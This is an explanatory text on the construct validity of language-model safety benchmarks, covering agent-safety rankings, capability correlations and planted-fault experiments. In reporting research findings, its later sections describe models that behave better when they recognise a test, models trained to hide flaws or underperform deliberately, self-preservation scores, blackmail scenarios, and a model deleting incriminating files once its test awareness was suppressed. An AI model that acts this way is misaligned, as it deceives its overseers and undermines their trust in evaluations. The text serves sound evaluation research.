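*Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark designers deal with coverage and other aspects of validity. (Rismani and colleagues' survey of ethics measures has the same main title.) Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a screening by GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, and they answered 21 questions about each.

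Only 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Without a definition, nobody can say which cases a test should cover. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were easy to get. Convenient items can subtly distort a test. For example, exams written for candidates without calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on those exams may not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

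About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, but an argument that the tasks were realistic was enough to count. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, and only 8.1% of them concerned alignment.

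### Agreement between tests

To compare two benchmarks, researchers usually rank the same models on each and compute Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on another, the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

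Suppose the airline wants a published test of whether models admit when they have no answer, because its assistant makes up rules when the retriever finds nothing. The airline finds two "safety" tests that claim to measure this, with results for the same 30 models on both. The correlations below are invented.

| | Safety test A | Safety test B | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test A | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
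| Safety test B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| General capability | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The convergent evidence is weak, because the two safety tests correlate at only 0.30. The discriminant evidence is worse for test A, which correlates at 0.80 with general capability. A partial correlation estimates how far A and B agree among equally capable models:

(0.30 − 0.80 × 0.35) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.35²)) ≈ 0.04

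So general capability could account for nearly all the agreement between the two tests.

Thirty models is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.30 runs from about −0.07 to 0.60, and the real uncertainty is greater if several of the models come from the same developer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a small set of models can be. The correlation between two agent-safety scores was −0.64 with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18. In a quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction.

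### Contradictory rankings of AI agents

Li and colleagues' comparison of twelve models, discussed earlier, used four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target. Li and colleagues ran each model on 50 cases from AgentHarm, 50 from InjecAgent, 250 from AgentDojo and about 80 from ODCV-Bench. The table shows the unsafe rates for four of the models.

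| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. The Kendall's *W* of 0.10 reported earlier comes from the 11 models with complete results and has a *p*-value of 0.94. It is lower than the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would give on average.

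The disagreement is only weak evidence against the benchmarks, because they cover three different risks. For example, a model can refuse to help a fraudster and still follow an instruction hidden in an email.

Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, so they provide the only convergent test. But 10 of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it cannot rank those 10. The difference in levels is more worrying, since three models followed every injected instruction on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues believe the AgentDojo result is genuine, partly because models kept a similar order across four of its simulated workplaces. A fault common to all four could produce the same consistency, so the 100% rates are worth rechecking before anyone relies on them.

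### Correlation with general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known use of discriminant evidence in AI safety in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and used the first principal component as a capability score. This is the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then correlated the models' capability scores with their safety scores, after reversing any safety scale on which a higher number meant less safe.

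| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
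| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at an average of 0.675. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, and that designers should report this correlation for every new safety benchmark. They also found that verbal arguments predicted poorly which benchmarks would correlate with capability.

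Later studies support part of this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own category. The individual correlations have been less stable. In the 2024 study, capability correlated negatively with resistance to all three kinds of jailbreak (−0.28 to −0.43). Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation among 21 models from 2024–25 (0.08), and a positive one among 41 models after adding newer ones (0.34). The jailbreaks and the models both changed between the studies, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the difference. For *PropensityBench*, which tests whether agents choose dangerous tools, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a general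 measure of model quality.

The formula for a benchmark's score can affect its correlation with capability as much as the choice of test does. Wang and colleagues used R-Judge, in which a model labels records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. The average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a set of exam questions. Its accuracy on safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. Both figures came from the same answers, so designers who report a correlation with capability should also say which score they used.

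### What 56 benchmarks had in common

Desai and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks into 11 concepts, such as reasoning, refusal and bias, based on what each benchmark's designers said it measured. They then removed four benchmarks on which the leading models barely differed and four on which answer formats had distorted the rankings, leaving 48.

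Capability benchmarks for the same concept usually agreed, but reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. A high "reasoning" score may therefore add little information beyond a "knowledge" score. Safety benchmarks, which covered refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, often had near-zero or negative correlations with one another, even within the same concept. Desai and colleagues caution that these low correlations don't necessarily mean the tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several separate things.

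For each pair of benchmarks, they also hid 20% of the individual answers and predicted them in two ways, first with one ability score per model for both benchmarks, then with a separate score for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate scores improved AUC by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks of the same concept and 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks. The improvement was largest, at 0.062, when one benchmark tested refusal of harmful requests and the other tested over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless ones. This supports discriminant validity, because designers created over-refusal tests to catch a fault that refusal tests miss.

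The accuracy score on the social-bias test BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The passage doesn't contain this information, so the correct choice is "not answerable". A model may choose "John" because it has learned a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these errors. Developers often report this score as their only measure of bias.

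The analysis doesn't separate general ability from the concepts, and general ability could explain much of the agreement between capability tests. But the main results held up when Desai and colleagues analysed 27 older and 26 newer models separately.

### How many things one score measures

Benchmarks can also combine several behaviours in one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for this in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines five safety benchmarks. Four of the five could plausibly measure how readily a model refuses harmful requests. On three of those four, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%.

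The data covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests inside a longer context and 100 attempts to get copyrighted text. Two language models had graded each response, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

To test whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the results, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a simple version, the chance that model *i* passes item *j* is

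*P*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

Here *θ*ᵢ is the AI system's tendency to refuse, *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the item separates AI systems. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, items that differ only in difficulty don't count as measuring separate constructs. A three-dimensional statistical model gives each AI system three values of *θ*, one for each type of item.

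Stewart and colleagues fitted these models to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest. They measured prediction error by log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual response, so lower is better. The last column converts log-loss back into a typical probability.

| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability given to the true result |
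|---|---|---|
| One dimension, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, by type of item | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, by topic of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

A three-dimensional model outperformed a one-dimensional model in all five random splits of the data, so HarmBench's total score does not isolate a single tendency. Comparing the three-dimensional model with one version of the one-dimensional model, which had a log-loss of 0.470, overstates the improvement. A simpler one-dimensional model had a much lower log-loss of 0.330, which suggests that the weaker version fitted badly.

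Copyright accounts for much of the separation. The estimated tendencies for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that reproducing protected text depends heavily on what a model memorised in training, whereas declining to explain a crime depends on its disposition to refuse. When they removed the copyright items, adding a second dimension lowered log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. The case for reporting copyright separately is therefore strong, and the case for separating direct from contextual requests is weaker.

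They then checked for differential item functioning, which occurs when groups with the same overall ability perform differently on a particular item. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Among models with similar overall refusal scores, 13 items favoured one developer. When they matched models separately on each type of item, only one item did. Matching on the total score may therefore have made some differences between developers look like faults in particular items, though matching by type can also hide real differences between developers.

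The audit applies to HELM's version of HarmBench, which has its own graders and scoring, and the result might have been different with the original scoring method. The audit also tests a label that Stewart and colleagues chose, since HELM reports a score for "harmfulness" and they interpreted it as reflecting one tendency called harmful refusal.

### Forecasting later behaviour

To test predictive validity, the airline would record each version's test score before release and compare it with the share of customers that version later misled. It would also check whether adding the safety score to a measure of general capability improves the forecast. A score that doesn't improve the forecast could still be a fair summary of past errors, but the airline would have no reason to use it in release decisions.

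Wang and colleagues come closest to this kind of study. They compared three agent-safety scores with the same models' behavior in three other tests. General capability correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, and the researchers could not detect any further contribution from the safety scores. But with about 20 models, the study would reliably detect only correlations of around 0.62 or more, so it could have missed a useful contribution.

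After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97), but only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios. AgentHarm may therefore forecast another kind of refusal but not what an agent does when its goals conflict with its employer's.

The study shows how well one test predicts the results of another, since none of these outcomes is later behaviour with real users. Li and colleagues report that designers of agent-safety benchmarks have not validated their results against incidents in deployment either.

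### When capability is a cause of safety

A correlation with capability counts against a benchmark only if the benchmark is meant to measure something separate from capability. One of the refund assistant's failure mechanisms is misreading the current policy. A model that reads better will probably do this less often, so a good test of misreading should correlate with capability, and a correlation near zero would be more suspicious than a clear positive one.

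Adjusting for capability can then remove a real effect. Suppose that better reading improves scores on both safety tests in the invented table and also protects customers. The partial correlation would still be close to zero (0.04), because the calculation removes the effect of reading ability. The same number would appear if test A measured general capability rather than safety, and the correlations alone don't show which explanation is right.

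Ren and colleagues use high correlations to make a different argument. They argue that if a safety property improves as models become more capable, safety researchers may do better to work on problems that more capable models will still have. That is a reasonable way to choose research topics, but the airline has a different decision to make, and it would benefit from a model that misleads fewer customers whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model.

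There is also evidence that capability is only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues found that, in their larger set of 41 models from 12 developers, models with similar capability scores differed in safety by developer. The comparison can't show whether training methods caused the difference, because developers differ in many other ways.

### When tests share a flaw

High agreement between benchmarks is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. If two refusal tests contain only harmful requests, they could agree perfectly and still give the top score to a useless model that refuses every request. An over-refusal test, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, would expose the problem.

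Shared formats can have a similar effect. Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they divided formats only into tests graded by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. In the bias benchmarks, results for race and gender from the same test were more alike than results for gender from two different tests.

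The high correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test needs the same scrutiny. Both reward a model for not complying with harmful requests, and both use graders from OpenAI's family of models. When Wang and colleagues tried an alternative grader for AgentHarm, the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, so the choice of grader seems to explain little of it. The overlap in what the tests reward remains a possible explanation.

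### What the correlations leave open about mechanism

All these correlations depend on differences between models. If every model repeats superseded rules equally often, that failure doesn't affect the rankings, however many customers it misleads. A statistical dimension is also a pattern in how models differ, and several processes can produce the same pattern. HarmBench could have passed the single-dimension test even if every model had refused by spotting alarming words, without recognising harm. Its score would then have been a poor guide to how models respond to harmful requests in innocent language.

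A correlation across models also may not predict what happens when the airline changes its one assistant. Suppose test A correlates at −0.70 with the rate of invented refund rules across 30 models. The airline can then use A to choose among those models. But if it trains the chosen model to do better on A, the rate of invented rules may not fall, because the model might learn the format of A's questions and still invent a rule when the retriever finds nothing. To find out, the airline has to change the suspected cause of the invented rules, then measure both the score on A and the rate of invented rules again.

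## Experiments that change the cause and watch the score

A team can test whether a score tracks a particular cause by changing only that cause and seeing whether the score changes. The team then introduces an unrelated fault, which should barely change the score. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that a symptom, such as a score that changes with the format of the prompt, may suggest an explanation, but identifying the cause takes evidence of the mechanism itself.

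Here, sensitivity is how far a score moves when someone introduces the cause it is meant to track, and specificity is how little it moves when someone introduces a different fault. In medicine, sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative.

### Planting old policies in the refund assistant's archive

Suppose the airline has two tests. One measures general accuracy on 1,000 ordinary refund questions. The other measures policy currency on 200 questions about rules that have changed, and counts an answer as wrong only if it repeats a superseded rule. An engineer plants superseded documents in a copy of the archive and runs both tests again with the same model, prompt and questions. She then removes the planted documents and swaps the language model for one with weaker reading comprehension. The results are invented.

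| Condition | General accuracy | Policy currency |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 92% | 95% |
| Superseded documents planted | 91% | 70% |
| Planted documents removed, weaker reader installed | 84% | 94% |

The policy-currency test drops by 25 points when superseded documents appear but by only 1 point when the model reads worse, so it is both sensitive and specific to superseded documents. General accuracy responds mainly to how well the model reads. An airline that watched only general accuracy would probably dismiss a change that misleads many of the customers who ask about new rules.

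General accuracy barely moves because few of its questions touch the fault. If 40 of the 1,000 questions concern changed rules, and the planted documents spoil a quarter of those answers, the drop is

0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 1 point.

A drop this small is also hard to tell from chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Ten extra errors could come from 10 answers getting worse and none getting better, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 500. They could also come from 40 getting worse and 30 getting better, and chance produces a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of multi-step AI workflows, altered the output of one step, re-ran the later steps and measured the change in the final result. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words,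 to 0 so that random variation would not look like an effect of the altered output.

Varying the amount of the fault gives further evidence. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark with seven types of fault, including stale context, at intensities from 0 to 0.5. The intensity is the probability of a fault at each step that uses a tool, so longer tasks tend to get more faults. At 0.1, a task with five such steps has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of at least one fault. The airline could plant 0, 10, 20 and 40 documents. If policy currency fell steadily as the number rose, the drop would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

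A score that doesn't change is harder to interpret, because the fault may never have taken effect. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) trained clean and faulty versions of each model from shared random seeds and compared five pairs. It kept a fault only if the differences consistently went in the expected direction. Five differences have 32 possible combinations of signs, so a fault can pass at the 5% level only if all five go in that direction.

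The airline can check its retriever log instead. An unchanged score doesn't show whether the test is sensitive if the retriever never returned the planted documents. If the retriever did return them and the model repeated their rules, an unchanged score shows that the test is insensitive, and the engineer should not discard that result as a failed experiment.

Planting superseded documents in the archive shows that they can cause errors, but not how many of today's errors they cause. To measure that, the engineer has to remove the superseded documents that were already there. If the policy currency score then rises from 95% to 99%, those documents accounted for 4 of the 5 points missing from a perfect score.

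### Seven faults in medical records of AI agents

In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) measured sensitivity and specificity for a whole set of scores. Their benchmark rates healthcare agents on seven aspects of how they work, such as whether an agent completed the required actions, used evidence about the right patient, and confirmed that an order went through. They took clean records of agents' work and put one fault into each, for example by deleting the check after an order. They left the final answer unchanged, so a test of the final answer alone would have missed every fault.

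For each pair of records, they calculated a selectivity margin:

margin = drop in the intended score − largest drop in any other score

The airline's policy-currency test has a margin of 25 − 1 = 24 points when someone plants superseded documents. These are three of Tang and Wang's seven results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Intended score | Drop | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Completing required actions | 0.373 | 0.326 |
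| Using evidence about the right patient | 0.109 | 0.087 |
| Confirming that actions took effect | 0.095 | 0.092 |

All seven margins were positive, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The researchers also tried to identify each planted fault from the score that fell most. Their balanced accuracy was 75.6%, compared with about 14% for guessing among seven faults. They identified only 46.2% of faults in patient evidence and 51.4% of breaches of conduct, the two types they most often confused. This may be because an agent that opens the wrong patient's record can be making both mistakes.

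Tang and Wang edited records of work that agents had already done, so their experiment tests the scoring well but is weaker evidence of the benchmark's value in a hospital. If a score depends on evidence that the agent made a check, deleting that evidence will almost certainly lower the score. An agent that really forgot to check might also behave differently in other ways that make the scores less clear.

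### Changing what the model reads

Researchers have long altered inputs to detect shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. In medical imaging, models that seemed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays had partly learned to recognise the hospital, which helped because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, similarly changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems while keeping the reasoning the same. Models' accuracy varied between versions that should have been equally easy for anyone who understood the method.

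Those experiments change something that should not affect performance. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), by contrast, changed whether a document still applied and checked whether the model detected the change. Their study, *Stale-Document Poisoning*, is the closest real counterpart to the refund assistant. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed, each with one document supporting the old answer and another supporting the new one.

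Researchers first asked each model the questions without documents and kept those it answered correctly. Then they supplied the outdated document. Without any instruction to trust it, this overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger model. In the control condition, models followed current documents in 97–100% of trials, so documents did not confuse them in general.

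Old and new documents differ in content as well as age, so Ahmed and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on 50 of the cases. They kept the old document, the question and the answer options the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The models should have accepted the document at the earlier date and rejected it at the later one, but the dates alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. This suggests that an expiry date on each of the airline's policies would be more useful than a publication date.

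*HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information in retrieval systems, found that outdated passages did more harm than having no relevant passage, because models without a relevant passage tended to express uncertainty. This is another reason to delete old pages even before a replacement is ready.

### Faults in the middle of a task

The results of planting a fault are harder to interpret when the system can look for evidence against it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) plants faults in simulated airline and retail tasks. In one case, an agent tries to change a reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, it has adopted the fault, though it could have found the error by reading the reservation again.

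The researchers ran 1,191 tasks with planted faults, using five agent configurations. In 44 of these runs, an agent adopted the fault and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the false information in only 17 of those runs, and too late in the other 27.

All 44 runs show that a fault can spread from a tool to a customer, but only the 17 can show that an agent went ahead despite contrary evidence. The difference affects the repair. If the agent checks the reservation too late, the airline should require it to re-read the reservation before replying. If the agent checks in time but ignores what it finds, the airline needs a better model or a separate program that blocks the reply.

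### Models trained to have a known flaw

Researchers can also plant a flaw in the model itself and see which tests detect it. They call the result a model organism, after the laboratory animals in which biologists study disease. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in how its training was scored. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective, and three teams found it. In a later exercise elsewhere, investigators who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

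Bricken and colleagues (2025) made the hidden-objective exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) described this work in *AuditBench*, extended it to a much wider range of flawed models, and built an AI investigator that could use different sets of tools. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring one country's interests. They trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the models not to admit to it. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

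| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat plus internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat plus a second model that writes varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

A tool's overall success rate can hide that it helps detect some behaviors and makes others harder to detect. In 41 of 64 runs with the Petri summaries, the investigator identified models that agree with users' mistakes, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded 37 times with the summaries and 60 times with chat alone.

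Sensitivity also depended on how the model was trained. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the flaw from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the flaw from conversations and received the stronger training, and 9 of 12 tools did worse there than ordinary chat. A developer who validated a test only on the easiest group would greatly overestimate its sensitivity.

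These figures are weak evidence about specificity because every model had a planted flaw, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty if the tenth was right. Steering towards honesty often produced confessions to misconduct the models had not been trained in, which would be a serious false alarm in a real investigation. To measure false alarms, Sheshadri and colleagues would need to include models without a planted flaw and count how often the investigator reported a flaw in them.

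### Changing a model's internal state

A language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations, which pass through its layers. Researchers can copy activations from one run into another or push them in a chosen direction (called steering). If the model's behaviour changes, the altered activations helped cause the change.

Ahmed and colleagues studied how a date affects a model's answer. They took two prompts that differed only in the date of the question, so that the same document was valid in one and outdated in the other. They then copied the activations at that date from the first prompt into the second, which raised the preference for the old answer by 23.08 logits in the large Qwen model and 7.82 in the large Llama model. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a shift of 7.82 multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 2,500.

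The controls make this more convincing. When the researchers copied activations at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, the preference moved by 0.04 logits or less. Copying a run's activations back into itself had essentially no effect. But because they used at most 20 cases per model, and chose ones where the model already responded to the date as expected, the experiment shows how the date can affect an answer, not how often it does.

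They also looked for the attention heads responsible, the components that move information between words. They picked candidates using 10 cases and tested them on 10 others. The effect held for 8 of 10 heads in Qwen and 7 of 15 in Llama. The same heads also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numerical thresholds, so altering them to fix outdated answers could easily disturb other comparisons.

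### Changing whether a model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good safety score may partly measure that recognition. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported causal evidence that recognising a test made models less likely to act covertly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

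For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published the same month, researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and measured its behaviour again. They found 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to tests, fiction or suspicious content, and steered the model away from each in turn. The table compares the results with those of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

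| Test | How often the unaltered model mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented opportunities for misconduct | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

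The 8–9% is the largest effect from any direction, and most produced between 0% and 5%. Steering along ten random directions of similar strength produced no misaligned actions, so the increase did not come just from disturbing the model. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Even the altered model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which supports the conclusion that the dependence was only partial.

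Results for other models also vary. For Claude Opus 4.6, in 2026, suppression modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or its suspicion might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would protect real users too. Thezvi responded that the second explanation should not be hard to test. One way would be to check whether the same internal signals are active during real attempts at misuse.

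*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why researchers should change awareness in both directions. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing awareness left the self-preservation score almost unchanged, but raising awareness cut it from 56.7% to 39.9%. The unaltered model used words associated with awareness in only 0.8% of responses, so there may have been little to suppress. Testing only suppression could have led researchers to conclude that awareness had no effect on the score.

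Another approach is to make the test harder to recognise. The UK's AI Security Institute used more realistic scenarios to test whether Claude Mythos 5 would undermine safety research, and Anthropic published the results in the model's system card in June 2026. Mythos 5 never mentioned being tested in one version of the test and mentioned it 1.3% of the time in another. But when the testers showed it pairs of real and synthetic records and asked which was which, it was right 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The institute said it therefore could not be confident that good results represented behaviour in deployment.

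A model's silence about being tested is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside paper, argues that Anthropic underestimated how aware that model was of being tested. It adds that most of the evaluators came from the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

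### Objections and replies

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws they planted in their models may be easier to find than flaws that arise naturally. Narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a flaw that develops over months of ordinary training may be more diffuse. To address this, they varied how they planted each behaviour, which at least exposes tests that work only on flaws planted in one way.

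*CatchBench* (2026), which plants faults in records of coding agents, sets conditions for a fair fault. The fault should correspond to a documented failure, and the altered run should resemble a clean one, so that a test can't detect the fault from an obvious oddity. People should confirm that the altered step is a real mistake. These conditions are hard to meet, and both types of fault in *CatchBench* fail one of them. The airline has an easier job than most because it can plant policies that it actually published and later replaced.

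Internal changes may also have side effects. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files until researchers suppressed its awareness, then deleted them without discussing the decision. Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might simply have degraded the model's reasoning. The researchers excluded garbled responses, and the random directions help rule out general damage.

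Comparing against random directions doesn't rule out a more specific side effect. The direction researchers call "awareness" may overlap with one that controls refusal, so suppressing it could weaken refusal directly. Anthropic considered this less likely because the prompts used to find some of the directions did not mention good or bad behaviour, but could not exclude it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes individual neurons that combine signals about awareness and refusal. This strengthens the objection, so a change in refusal after steering is not enough to show that awareness caused it.

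Researchers can check for side effects by changing awareness in more than one way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Adding a sentence to the prompt that said the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, while steering the model's activations had a weaker effect. If both methods shift behaviour in the same direction, a side effect of only one of them is a less likely explanation. The added sentence can have its own side effects, though, because a model may treat it as an instruction or not believe it.

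The hardest objection to answer is that a score can respond to a planted cause even when a different cause operates in deployment. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports, for example, that steering a model with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please people, raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. An experimenter who had tested only the scheming features might have taken the increase as evidence of a hidden plan. Testing rival causes side by side guards against this mistake, but only for the causes researchers think to include.

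The airline can also run the experiment in reverse, starting from real mistakes. Suppose it has 60 wrong answers from actual conversations, and an engineer who read the logs blames superseded policies for 40 of them. She can ask the assistant those 40 questions again with the superseded pages removed and everything else unchanged. If 35 answers become correct, her diagnosis was mostly right. If only 10 do, most of those answers were wrong for another reason, and a policy-currency test would be measuring the wrong cause even if it had passed every planted-fault experiment.

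## How benchmarks themselves fail

A fault in a benchmark's questions, answer key, grading program or presentation can mislead anyone who relies on the score. If the airline's answer key still contains an old refund deadline, an engineer may conclude that a correct assistant is wrong and spend a week repairing it. Her mistaken conclusion is the effect of the benchmark's failure.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, analysed 26 language-model benchmarks using a method called BenchRisk. They define a failure mode as a way a benchmark could give its user faulty information for a real-world decision. From the benchmarks' public documentation, they collected 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations, which are practices that make a failure less likely or less serious.

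### How BenchRisk works

BenchRisk scores each benchmark on five dimensions:

- comprehensiveness: whether the items cover what the benchmark claims to cover
- intelligibility: whether users can understand the result
- consistency: whether random variation in the score is small
- correctness: whether the score is free from bias
- longevity: whether the benchmark stays reliable over time, for instance after developers have seen its questions.

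Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, where 1 means the benchmark could immediately and permanently lose all its usefulness. Its likelihood starts at 1, on the pessimistic assumption that the failure will happen unless someone prevents it. Each mitigation removes a fixed fraction of the remaining likelihood, severity or both, so two mitigations that each halve the likelihood reduce it from 1 to 0.25.

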